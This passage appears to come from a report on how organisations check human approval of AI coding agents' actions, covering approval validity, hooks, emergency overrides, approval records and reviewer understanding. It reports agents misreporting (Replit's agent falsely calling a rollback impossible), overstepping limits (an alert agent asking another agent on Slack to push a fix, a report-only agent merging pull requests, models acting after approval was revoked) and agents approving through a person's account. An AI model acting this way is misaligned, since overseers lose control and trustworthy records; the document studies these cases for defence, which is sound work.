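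The access system then makes the change, so the agent can never grant permissions. The system reads the account's new permissions back from the database and saves them alongside Ines's approval. The lecture requires this check because an agent's own report is not evidence. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't. At 16:00 the system removes the access.

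Checking each fact separately can let through a change that no valid approval covers. Suppose Ines had approved version 14, then approved version 15, and then withdrawn the second approval. Separate checks that a valid approval exists and that version 15 is current would both pass, although the only valid approval is for version 14. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this pooling. It proposes requiring one complete approval that covers the exact action and is still valid at the moment of the change. The service has to check the approval in the same operation that makes the change, because otherwise someone could withdraw it between the check and the change.

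Such mistakes have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something important had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. The advisories show that the problem occurs but not how often.

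He also tested five AI models on tasks in which the approval could change partway through. The prompt stated the authorisation rule. When nothing alerted the models to a change, all five usually finished the task without valid approval, even when they could have looked up the change. Alerting them promptly prevented nearly all of these violations by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

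In coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed a bug and tried to publish the fix to the live system after their approval had been revoked. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all twelve attempts. A service that also checked the approval accepted none, and in eleven of the twelve cases the agent then published to a test system, which its instructions allowed as a fallback. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average, so any noticeable delay would come from waiting for a person to approve.

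Santos-Grueiro tested his own design, which protects only actions that go through the checking service. Somebody also has to list the facts each approval depends on. If the insurer's request had left out the role's version, the new permission to delete rows would have been allowed under Ines's approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses approved actions that wait in a queue. Each authorisation includes the version number of the current permissions, and the organisation raises that number when it withdraws any of them. An action authorised under an old number needs a new authorisation, even if the agent saved the old one.

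### Approval hooks and blanket grants

Hooks can apply the same idea inside an agent tool. Anthropic's fuller sample hook lets the agent release freely to the development system. The person running the session must confirm most staging releases. The hook allows a release to the live system only if it finds a change ticket that someone has approved for that exact version. If the agent fixes another bug after the approval, the new version needs a new approval.

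Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the hook. It recognises each system by a server name, and whoever adds a server chooses its name, so a server called "deploy-dev" could lead to the live system. An engineer can also change the hook's result by altering the session it runs in. Anthropic therefore recommends that the live deployment server check the ticket too. The agent must not be able to edit tickets, or it could approve its own release.

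If a hook asks for confirmation while Claude Code is running unattended, Claude Code treats the missing answer as a refusal. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer after a set time, and usually blocking the action if nobody responds.

Many approval prompts also offer to remember the answer. Suppose Tomas gets tired of confirming staging releases and saves a rule that allows every release command. The agent's next release may go to the live system, and the tool won't pause for his approval. A rule that allowed only "release the refund page to staging" would have spared him most of the same confirmations.

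AWS advises against blanket grants. It also suggests excluding high-risk actions from standing approval or having a reviewer reconfirm that approval at set intervals. Anthropic's managed settings can stop engineers from saving their own permissions and disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

People who see fewer approval prompts also have less reason to save a broad rule. Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows* recommends asking for approval at merges, deployments and access to secrets, while letting agents read and search freely. Reading can still expose secrets, however, and Anthropic's sample settings block an agent from reading a project's `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords.

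### When one agent asks another

A hook applies only to the session it runs in, and an agent may be able to have another agent act for it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, described such a case at the company in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026).

The company has an agent that responds to alerts by reading the logs, looking for the cause, writing a report and sometimes drafting a fix. Its account can only read the live system's logs, write documents and post in the company's chat channels on Slack, so it can't deploy anything. After an upgrade to its model, the agent contacted another Claude agent on Slack without anyone telling it to. The second agent could write code, and the first asked it to push the fix. A human review stopped the request.

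Clinton doesn't say whether the fix was any good, and it may well have been. The agent doesn't seem to have broken a technical limit either, because it was allowed to post messages. Its list of permissions was accurate but understated what it could bring about. If the second agent had been able to deploy on request, the first could in effect have deployed too.

Anthropic still lets its agents talk to each other on Slack, and logs their messages. Clinton concludes that limits should apply to access and actions, rather than depend on a model's instructions or on assumptions about what it can do. The upgrade supports this, since the agent's permissions apparently did not change. An organisation that reviews an agent's access should therefore ask which other agents will act on that agent's messages, and ensure that a reserved action still requires a person when another agent requests it.

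### Emergency overrides

Suppose an insurer's claims portal fails at three in the morning and the person who must approve the fix is asleep. The insurer may not need to bypass the normal approval, because engineers can approve a rollback in advance. If a rollback doesn't help, someone needs a way to bypass that approval.

Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting an emergency override to the team responsible for keeping the service running, which should test it regularly. For its most sensitive services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The only exception is when the access system has locked everyone out. Google stores the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records everything done with them.

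GitHub's default bypass is looser, because any administrator can push a waiting deployment through after entering a comment. The insurer could disable this for its live system and instead have a second person grant the on-call engineer a temporary override.

No agent should be able to use an emergency override, because an agent that could declare an emergency could skip every approval the insurer had set up. An agent can still find the cause of the problem and prepare the fix while the engineer is getting online.

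Access should end automatically, perhaps after an hour, and an engineer who needs longer should make a new request. Code released in an emergency needs a deadline as well. Google runs a daily check that finds programs released under its emergency procedure and notifies their owners, so that an unreviewed fix doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

A Google developer who bypasses the release check has to give a reason. Google saves the reason with a reference to a copy of the released code, and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service. Barrett and colleagues warn that a log entry showing that someone opened a command session reveals little about what they did in it. Narrow commands are better, even in an emergency, if they can solve the problem.

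At Google, a team might review the past week's overrides in its regular meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a system she doesn't need. A central team looks across the company for signs of an intruder. If the same override appears every week, engineers probably need a safe tool for that task.

A company with two engineers can't always find a second person at three in the morning. It could let the on-call engineer act alone, automatically message the other, and have them review the action the next day.

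## Can the record show that a person made the decision?

A platform's record can show that a person's account approved a change, but not that the person decided to accept it. GitHub saves four main facts about an approval. After Ines approves the lower refund limit, the record might look like this:

```
Account:    ines
Revision:   4f1c9a2
State:      approved
Time:       9 November, 10:42
```

The record would be the same whether Ines spent 15 minutes reading the policy before she clicked the button, decided to accept the change after reading an agent's summary and told the agent to submit her approval, or was at lunch while an agent reviewed the change and approved it with her token. If support staff later pay out too many refunds, the insurer will ask Ines why she accepted the new limit, even if the agent accepted it without her.

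### 263 approved merges at a startup

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Manji is the technical lead of an engineering team with two other members. He ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account, and no agent had its own identity. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, while another ran the merges. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had chosen to use approval by someone other than the author as evidence that it controlled changes.

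The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. He inferred the link for the other 428, which had no marker but came from his account. He could check 342 of the inferred cases against saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, and found that agents had opened 330 of them.

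To find out who had submitted each approval, Manji searched the transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched each command to the event GitHub recorded. He checked 30 matches by hand and found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so his go back only to 14 September, but they cover every week the team worked under the approval rule.

He then tested every merge, leaving out a bot's library updates. A merge passed if GitHub's records met both of these conditions:

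- Before the merge, someone other than the author had approved the exact revision that was merged. This had to be the reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody could have dismissed it.
- The latest run of the required check to start on that revision before the merge had also finished by then, and had succeeded.

A working branch rule should guarantee both conditions, but the test doesn't rely on GitHub having enforced the rule. It therefore also catches merges made while the rule was off, merges into branches the rule didn't cover, and merges where a tool misreported a failed check. Checking all 786 pull requests takes only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could run the test every night.

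During the first ten weeks, when administrators could still merge without approval, only 103 of 391 merges into the main branch passed. In a short transition period, 41 of 59 passed. From 3 October, when the team began enforcing the rule without exceptions, all 263 passed. The agents' account could also change the branch settings.

Of the 263 merges that passed, 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent submitted through Manji's account. All 71 pull requests were opened from the engineers' accounts, and 57 of them also had an agent's marker. For those 57, GitHub shows one person approving another's work, although agents had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

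### What the 71 approvals mean

Nobody can establish who decided on any of the 71 approvals. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and had a session pass them on, so the approvals don't prove that 71 changes went in without a human decision. He left others to sessions that he had told to review critically, and he kept no record of which were which. The table shows what each source reveals about who decided on a pull request that his account approved and merged.

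| Step | GitHub's record | Agents' transcripts | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the change | The account that opened it, and sometimes a marker | The session that opened it | How much an agent wrote |
| Review the code | Nothing | The session's own review | What any person read |
| Decide to accept it | Nothing | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submit the approval | Account, revision and time | The session that submitted it | Nothing |
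| Merge | Account and time | Usually the session or script that ran it | On whose instruction |

The transcripts are much more informative than GitHub's record, but they don't record the decision either. Most of the approval commands ran a small script that approved a change only if every check on the exact revision had passed. An investigator can confirm that the script worked as designed and still not know whether Manji had looked at the code.

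The other 192 merges relied on an approval from an engineer's account. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and couldn't check whether people had submitted those approvals, so he asked both engineers about their reviews. One said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the comments, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. Asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

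The same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer had written the condition in the review text, which the branch rule doesn't check. A reviewer who wants something fixed before the merge should use GitHub's "request changes" option instead of approving with a comment.

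By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live system, so an auditor would probably include those 43 in the changes to be tested. Manji expects an auditor to attribute the approvals to him. He suggests disclosing that agents submitted them and showing that somebody with authority owned each decision. No auditor has judged this evidence, so it isn't clear whether those steps would be enough.

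The study covers one company with three people, and the fully enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji studied his own team, manages the two engineers he questioned, and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. The 27% therefore describes how he chose to work and isn't an estimate for other companies. One company is enough to support his more important finding, that a branch rule can work perfectly even when the approvals don't show whether a person made the decision.

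### The same gap in public projects

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 completed pull requests from public GitHub projects by who started and who approved each one. They treated the account that made the first commit as the initiator and the account that merged the change as the approver. Most of the pull requests date from spring and summer 2025.

Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. People started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Nearly all merges came from people's accounts, whichever tool the team used. Automation merged 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged. A person had reviewed 33 of these before the merge, so in those cases the bot was probably carrying out that person's decision.

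The remaining 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided to merge them, or a person may have told GitHub to merge them automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents authorised by themselves.

That limit seems too firm to me, because it assumes that only people use people's accounts. Chung and Hassan identified agents by GitHub's label for bot accounts and by words such as "copilot" or "claude" in the account name. Their method would presumably have classed all 71 of Bashi AI's merges as approved by a person. Public projects in 2025 may have had few such cases, but the data can't rule them out.

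Account names may also explain part of the difference between the tools. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), which uses the same collection of pull requests, Copilot and Devin work through their own accounts. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the account of whoever started the agent, so a change written entirely by Claude Code can look like a developer's work. Cursor still falls into the agent-started group, perhaps because its commits named the agent.

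Counting the merging account as the approver also shows little about how well the code was reviewed. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in their data. The merge can also hide a person's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that reviewers explicitly took part in 15.4% of merged agent pull requests, either by giving feedback that the agent acted on or by changing the code themselves. In one case, a reviewer corrected Copilot's code and then merged it, so the result was partly the reviewer's work.

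### What each remedy proves

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to approve or merge anything without a person's decision, but Bashi AI's experience suggests this is unreliable. In August, Manji's team started a research-only agent with explicit instructions to report and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October. A mechanism fully backed three and partly backed seven, and the other 35 existed only as text. An AI model helped with this classification and nobody repeated it independently, so the exact split is uncertain.

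**Separate agent identities.** If the insurer's agent has its own account, `claims-agent`, anything under that name came from the agent. But an approval under Ines's name proves that she gave it only if no agent can use her account. On GitHub, an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the insurer would still need its rule that only people can be code owners.

Giving the agent a separate identity can also let one person control both the request for a change and its approval. When an agent opens a pull request through Marta's account, GitHub treats her as the author and doesn't let her approve it. Once the agent uses `claims-agent`, Marta is no longer the author, so she could ask for a change and approve it herself. The record would still be more accurate than before.

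GitHub closes this gap for its own agent by not counting the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request. *Review output from Copilot* calls for another reviewer's approval, and that approval proves that an account other than the requester's accepted the change.

The rule wouldn't have helped with Bashi AI's 71 merges. The engineers had opened those pull requests and the approvals came through Manji's account, so the requester and the approver already had different accounts. The rule also depends on GitHub having a record of who asked for the work. If a developer starts another company's agent on her laptop, GitHub may record only the account that the agent uses. A company could write its own required check that compares the approver with the person who started the session, as long as the agent can't edit the record of who started it.

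The insurer could reserve approval credentials for people by keeping Ines's token off every machine where an agent runs, or by requiring a physical key that she has to touch for each approval. If a key is required, someone holding it must have been present when the approval went through. Ines may still have touched it without reading anything, but she can't later say that an agent approved the change while she was away.

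This slows a team down somewhat. The 71 merges at Bashi AI took place over two weeks, about five a day. If Manji had spent 15 minutes reading each one before approving it himself, he would have needed about an hour and a quarter a day. A team of three can spare that time, but a company whose agents produce ten times as many changes would need more approvers or a shorter list of decisions reserved for people.

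**Decision records that agents can't write.** An agent can end its review with "approved on Ines's instruction", but this is only the agent's claim. Manji argues that a decision record counts as independent evidence only if it reaches the system through a channel that the agent can't use. A person's own approval can serve as that record if no agent holds their credentials. Manji also recommends that teams define what an approval means. By one engineer's account, an approval at Bashi AI meant that the approving engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line.

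A more useful record for the refund limit might include a sentence from Ines: "I checked the new limit against last year's refunds and relied on the tests for the rest." It takes her half a minute to write and gives an investigator something to question her about. Writing one for a spelling correction would waste time, so the insurer should ask for it only on changes it reserves for people.

**Signed process evidence.** Kainan and Hershman propose a record that ties an agent's sessions to a commit. It can also list the tools used, the instructions in force and the people who reviewed the work. A delivery platform could refuse any change that lacks such a record or whose record names no reviewer. Their format makes naming a reviewer optional, so a company would have to require it itself.

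A valid signature proves that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that it doesn't prove the contents are true or complete and can't prevent someone from deleting the record. The software that runs the agent would produce the record, so if that software writes "reviewed by Ines" without asking her, the record is false even though its signature is valid. In their example, the same person appears as both accountable owner and reviewer. A company that requires two people should check that both fields are filled in and that the names differ.

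| Measure | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities | That an agent's account took an action | Whether an agent also used a person's account |
| GitHub's requester rule | That an account other than the requester's approved Copilot's change | Whether a person was using that account |
| Approval credentials that only people hold | That someone holding the credential approved | What they read first |
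| Decision records that agents can't write | That a named person accepted a certain revision | Whether they understood it |
| Signed process evidence | That a known signer linked certain sessions to a commit | Whether the record is true and complete |

The measures work best together, but I would start with the credentials. If a company gives its agents new accounts but leaves people's tokens within their reach, its records are better labelled but a person's approval is no more reliable. This order is my judgement, as there is little evidence from practice. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. He plans to give them their own identity before the audit.

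Some proposals would change the pull request itself. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) surveyed 44 documents that took a position on their future. Nine would keep pull requests and add tools around them, nine would attach a new kind of record, and 11 would replace them with another unit of work. Twelve would restrict who may submit pull requests, and two would keep pull requests but leave GitHub. Only one would abolish both pull requests and human review.

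Several of these proposals would move the review and the reasons for a change into the agent's conversation or session record. This would help a later reader see what a person had asked for. But a long conversation in which Marta says "looks good" about one part doesn't show that she accepted the final version. Whatever replaces the pull request would still need a step where a person accepts one exact revision.

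### Who signs off in open-source projects

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long put their names on their changes. They send these changes, called patches, to maintainers, the developers in charge of each part of the kernel. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

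The 5 November 2026 text of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line because "only humans can legally certify" the statement. The person submitting the patch must review all AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that looks for bugs may write a fix, test it and prepare the commit, but it must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself".

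The sign-off line is ordinary text, so an agent with access to a contributor's computer could type it. The ban on agents adding it is therefore advisory, like the instructions in an agent's instruction file, and a sign-off is weaker proof of a person's presence than an approval that needs a physical key. The sign-off is more useful for establishing responsibility. The policy makes the submitter responsible for everything in the patch, so a contributor who lets an agent add the line can't easily blame the agent afterwards.

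Kernel records also distinguish who claims to have examined a patch from who took responsibility for passing it on, two roles that GitHub's approval combines. A July 2026 patch by Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* has "Reviewed-by" lines from three developers and sign-offs from Brauner and Jonathan Corbet. A company could copy this by asking approvers to state whether they read the change or are trusting someone else's review.

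That patch concerned a disclosure rule that the kernel has since abandoned. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the original policy came with Linux 7.0. The policy also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag when AI had helped. At first the tag had to name the model. Brauner's patch shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), because naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave readers little information.

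On 9 October, Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, proposed removing the tag after the kernel's maintainers had agreed to this at their annual summit. According to *Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA*, another developer, Jeff Layton, had argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the tag still advertised AI companies, and that nobody was sure why the project was collecting the information. The policy's text of 5 November no longer includes the tag.

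Laurent Pinchart, who also works on the kernel, objected to removing the tag unless another form of compulsory disclosure replaced it. He argued that a rule sets expectations even if some people cheat. His argument has some merit, since a maintainer may want to read a patch differently if an AI system wrote it. But Koolstra (2026) had pointed out in July, in *Re*, that the useful information is what the AI system did, and a tag that reads only "LLM" doesn't provide it. The AI system might have written the whole patch or only corrected the grammar in its description.

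Bashi AI's figures support Layton's first reason. Only 229 of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents, or about 35%, carried a marker, because only some sessions added one. Anyone relying on the markers would have missed most of the agents' work. The kernel project was probably right to drop the tag and keep the sign-off. A maintainer can learn almost nothing from a missing tag, but a missing sign-off is obvious and is a reason to reject the patch.

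Other projects have stricter rules. NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, and System76 has banned AI content in its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Like a disclosure tag, a ban usually depends on contributors being honest about how they wrote the code. The founder of jPOS, a payment software project, has proposed that outsiders contribute prompts instead of code, and that maintainers refine the prompts and generate the code. The maintainers would then know which model and instructions had produced the code, but they would still have to decide whether to accept it.

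Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected Pinchart's objection, arguing that the project should expect developers to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. Mesa, a graphics software project, already requires people who submit generated code to understand it, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). A maintainer can test this by asking the submitter to explain a line of the patch.

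## Why must the approver understand the affected code?

A change can be correct on its own and still break the system it joins. An approver can foresee this only if she knows what the rest of the system depends on. Ines could read every line of a pull request and confirm her approval with a physical key, but the record of that approval would be worth little if she didn't know how the code was used.

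### A tidy change that leaks claims

The insurer's customer portal reaches the older system's limit of 50 requests a second on Monday mornings, so an engineer asks an agent to keep recent answers in a cache, a temporary store. The agent writes this:

```
def claims_for(policy_number):
    saved = cache.get(policy_number)
    if saved is not None:
        return saved
    answer = old_system.fetch(policy_number)
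    cache.set(policy_number, answer, seconds=60)
    return answer
```

The function looks for a saved result under the policy number. If there is none, it queries the older system and saves the result for a minute. The code is short and clear, the tests pass, and the Monday problem goes away.

But the insurer also sells group policies to employers, and all 400 employees at one company share a policy number. This was harmless before because the connection to the older system adds the logged-in customer's identity to each request, and the older system returns only that person's claims. Now, when one employee opens the page, the portal saves her claims, including one for psychiatric care, under the shared number. A colleague who opens the page 20 seconds later sees her claims instead of his own.

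The fix is to save each answer under both the policy number and the customer's identity. The tests missed the fault because every customer in the test data has a separate policy. An engineer who had worked on group policies would probably have asked about them straight away. Tomas, who knows the programming language well but works on payments, could study the function for an hour and find nothing wrong.

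An AI reviewer might have caught this too, since it can search the whole repository faster than any person and both missing facts may be written down somewhere in the code. But somebody would then have to decide whether the warning was right or just another false alarm, and that also takes knowledge of group policies. If the rule about shared numbers exists only in the sales contracts, a search of the code won't find it.

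For the cache, the approver needs to know which pages use the function, whose data passes through it, how a failure would show and how to reverse the change, but she doesn't need to know the code by heart. General skill isn't enough to answer these questions. The payment card standard's rule on manual review requires reviewers who know how to review code and write it securely, and Tomas would meet that requirement.

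### What studies of human reviewers found

Reviewers at Microsoft described understanding the change as their main difficulty. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 employees from 16 product teams review code, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among both managers and programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as the top reason for review. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors, and five of the 570 concerned security.

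The researchers attributed this gap to how well reviewers understood the code. Programmers said finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and much more than tidying the code. Some admitted looking for obvious bugs when they didn't know the code. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. They described that feedback as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults.

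In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, another study at Microsoft, Bosu, Greiler and Bird examined which review comments helped the programmer who wrote the change. When reviewers had no earlier experience of that part of the code, programmers considered only about a third of their comments useful. Reviewers' comments had improved by the third time they reviewed the same part. Programmers aren't neutral judges of comments on their own work, but it is hard to see why they would favour reviewers who knew the code well enough to criticise it.

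Studies of defects support the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases from three open-source projects, Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They compared these counts with the share of changes reviewed (coverage) and how actively reviewers took part (participation). They allowed for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size, complexity and earlier defects.

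Low review coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component, and low review participation with up to five. Coverage was significantly linked to defects in only two of the four releases. This makes sense if some reviewers approved changes without discussing them, because those changes still count as reviewed. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up on the same projects, found that reviewers' subject expertise was also significantly linked to quality.

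Other researchers have studied who wrote the code, on the theory that a main author knows it and looks after it. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues measured authorship in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They defined a minor contributor as anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component. Components with many minor contributors, or without a dominant author, tended to have more faults before release and more failures after it.

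Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the work on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, using single files and folders instead of whole programs. Their model used ownership figures to predict which folders had needed a bug fix. About 76% of the folders it flagged had needed one, and it found about 60% of all the folders that had. An earlier study of open-source projects had cast doubt on the link between ownership and bugs, but Greiler and colleagues objected that it had applied the 5% threshold to single files, which have far fewer contributors than a Windows component. The strength of the link does seem to vary between projects. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, found it to different degrees in Windows, the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser.

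These studies concern code that people wrote, and they mostly show correlation. Difficult code may have both more contributors and more bugs because it is difficult, and a team that discusses its changes properly probably tests them properly too. Adjusting for size and complexity removes only part of this problem.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives better evidence of cause. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI system. The label made no clear difference. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, even though a reviewer who can't follow a change could refuse it or ask for help.

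A short revision in an experiment is simpler than a real pull request, where a reviewer can run the code and question its author. But I expect security flaws to be at least as hard to spot as ordinary errors, since code with a security flaw often works correctly for honest users, as the cache does for everyone with an individual policy.

### What reviewers want when AI wrote the change

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they considered mainly AI-written. Each person answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

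| What respondents chose | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what usually settles an approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what usually settles it | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They would block the change if part of it stayed uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would make them stop and ask for more | 14.6% | 29.3% |
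| A statement of ownership is among the most useful things to receive in advance | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| A named maintenance owner is among the most useful things to receive in advance | 13.8% | 12.6% |

Respondents were less willing to accept passing tests as proof that an AI-written change was correct, but more of them would use tests to investigate it. For AI-written changes, 65% would run or inspect tests to check difficult logic, compared with 52% for human-written ones. In the cache example, a pass may not be enough because an agent that doesn't know about group policies probably won't write a test for them.

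The last two rows of the table show that when AI had written the change, respondents placed more value on a person's statement that "I can explain and maintain this change," but no more on having a named maintenance owner. A code-owners file names an owner but doesn't include that statement.

For AI-written changes, 57.5% of respondents said the prompter's expertise affected their initial trust, and 32.3% said the tool's reputation did. Only 44.1% said the prompter's familiarity with the subsystem did, compared with 72.5% who said an author's familiarity mattered for human-written changes. Part of the drop may come from the different wording. Giving the prompter's familiarity less weight would also be sensible, because an author who knows the subsystem has used that knowledge in writing the code, whereas a prompter may know it equally well but never have checked the result against that knowledge.

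Of the 225 people who answered an open question about approval, 158 said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Their most common reason, given by about 40% of them, was that the change might not fit the project's context or unwritten constraints. The caching problem is an example of this. About 30% mentioned that the code had no author who could explain or defend it.

The survey asked developers how they review code but didn't observe them doing it. The questions about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, which may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. Even so, about half named the same deciding factor for both kinds of change. In the survey, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, but in the experiment with 385 developers, labelling a change as AI-written made no clear difference to their decisions. The tasks were different, so the results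 don't contradict each other. Still, developers who say they reason through every critical case may not always do so in practice.

### The tracing condition

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a version of the same requirement in 2018, in an account of meaningful human control developed mainly for autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

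A good approval record satisfies only part of the tracing condition. If Tomas approves the cache, an investigator can trace the leak to his account and confirm that he personally approved the change. But nobody identified in the record understood what the change would do to group policies. The insurer could blame Tomas, but whoever made him the approver for code he had never worked on would bear more responsibility.

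The tracing condition allows people to approve effects in advance if they have already thought them through. Suppose an engineer who knows about group policies writes a required check that rejects any cache of customer data whose key lacks a customer's identity. If a later change passes that check, investigators can trace this aspect of the change to her understanding, even if she is on holiday when it merges. For any other effect, the person who understands has to look at the change itself.

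The condition is also vague about how much understanding is enough. Nobody foresees every effect of a change to a large system, so even an engineer who had asked the right questions about the cache might still have missed something. A reasonable standard is that she understood the risks a competent colleague on the same system would have raised.

### Owners who have never read the code

Requiring a code owner's approval is supposed to bring in somebody who understands the code, but a listed owner may never have read it. An engineer who joined the list in 2023 remains listed even after agents have rewritten every file in the folder.

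Research on code ownership can't show how serious this is, because it measures knowledge by counting changes. Greiler and colleagues explicitly assume that an engineer has to know about a file to change it, however few lines she touches. That was reasonable in 2015. But suppose agents working through Tomas's account make 280 of the 300 changes to the refunds folder in six months, and his colleagues write the other 20. By the measure used in the Windows study, he owns 93% of the folder, though he may have read very little of it. If the agents have their own account, that account becomes the main author, and the figures at least show that people wrote hardly any of the code.

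Rahman and colleagues call the result "understanding and ownership debt". A team takes on this debt when it merges a change even though nobody can explain it or name its assumptions, and nobody has accepted responsibility for it. This can happen even when the code is small, readable and apparently correct. The survey shows that reviewers worry about this debt, but it didn't measure the debt or follow any code after its merge, so it doesn't show that the debt is building up.

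Engineers have long learned each other's code partly by reviewing it, and nearly everyone Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for doing reviews. When reviewers didn't understand something, they often went to talk to the author in person. They can't have that conversation with an agent whose session has closed. In the 2026 survey, 71% of respondents would ask the author to clarify difficult logic in a human-written change, but only 50% would ask the person behind an AI-written one. When ranking how they spend their review time, respondents also put running the code higher for AI-written changes, and understanding the intent and writing feedback lower. If they work as they say, they may check each change adequately and still learn less about the system.

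Owners may not notice that they are losing their understanding of the code. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code, not approving it, and the experiment didn't test how well they understood it. But the results suggest that a developer's confidence in code she produced with AI help is unreliable. The insurer would therefore learn very little by asking owners whether they still feel they know the code in their folders.

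Knowing that AI wrote the code may help approvers check it a little better. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues with 28 students, those who knew that the code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at it. This supports telling approvers which code an agent wrote, though knowing this won't teach them about group policies.

### Keeping ownership current

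The insurer can start by checking which owners still work with the code. A script could list, for each protected path, the owners who have written or reviewed a change there in the past three months. It should leave out changes an agent made through an owner's account. This check finds owners who have moved to other work, but it can't distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

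A short conversation can show whether an owner still understands the code. Once a quarter, a colleague could pick a recent change and ask the owner what it relies on, what would break if it were wrong, and how anyone would notice. The owner may look at the code and use an agent to find her way around it, as she would in an outage. If she can't answer after 15 minutes, she should come off the list of approvers until she has caught up. For 12 owners, these conversations would take about six hours of staff time a quarter, counting both people. Managers shouldn't use the answers in performance reviews, or owners will rehearse them.

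The Microsoft finding that reviewers' comments had improved by the third review suggests a trial period for new owners, in which each reviews at least three changes alongside an existing owner before her approval counts. Three may not be enough for a folder full of agents' code, because Microsoft's reviewers were learning from code whose writers worked nearby and could explain it.

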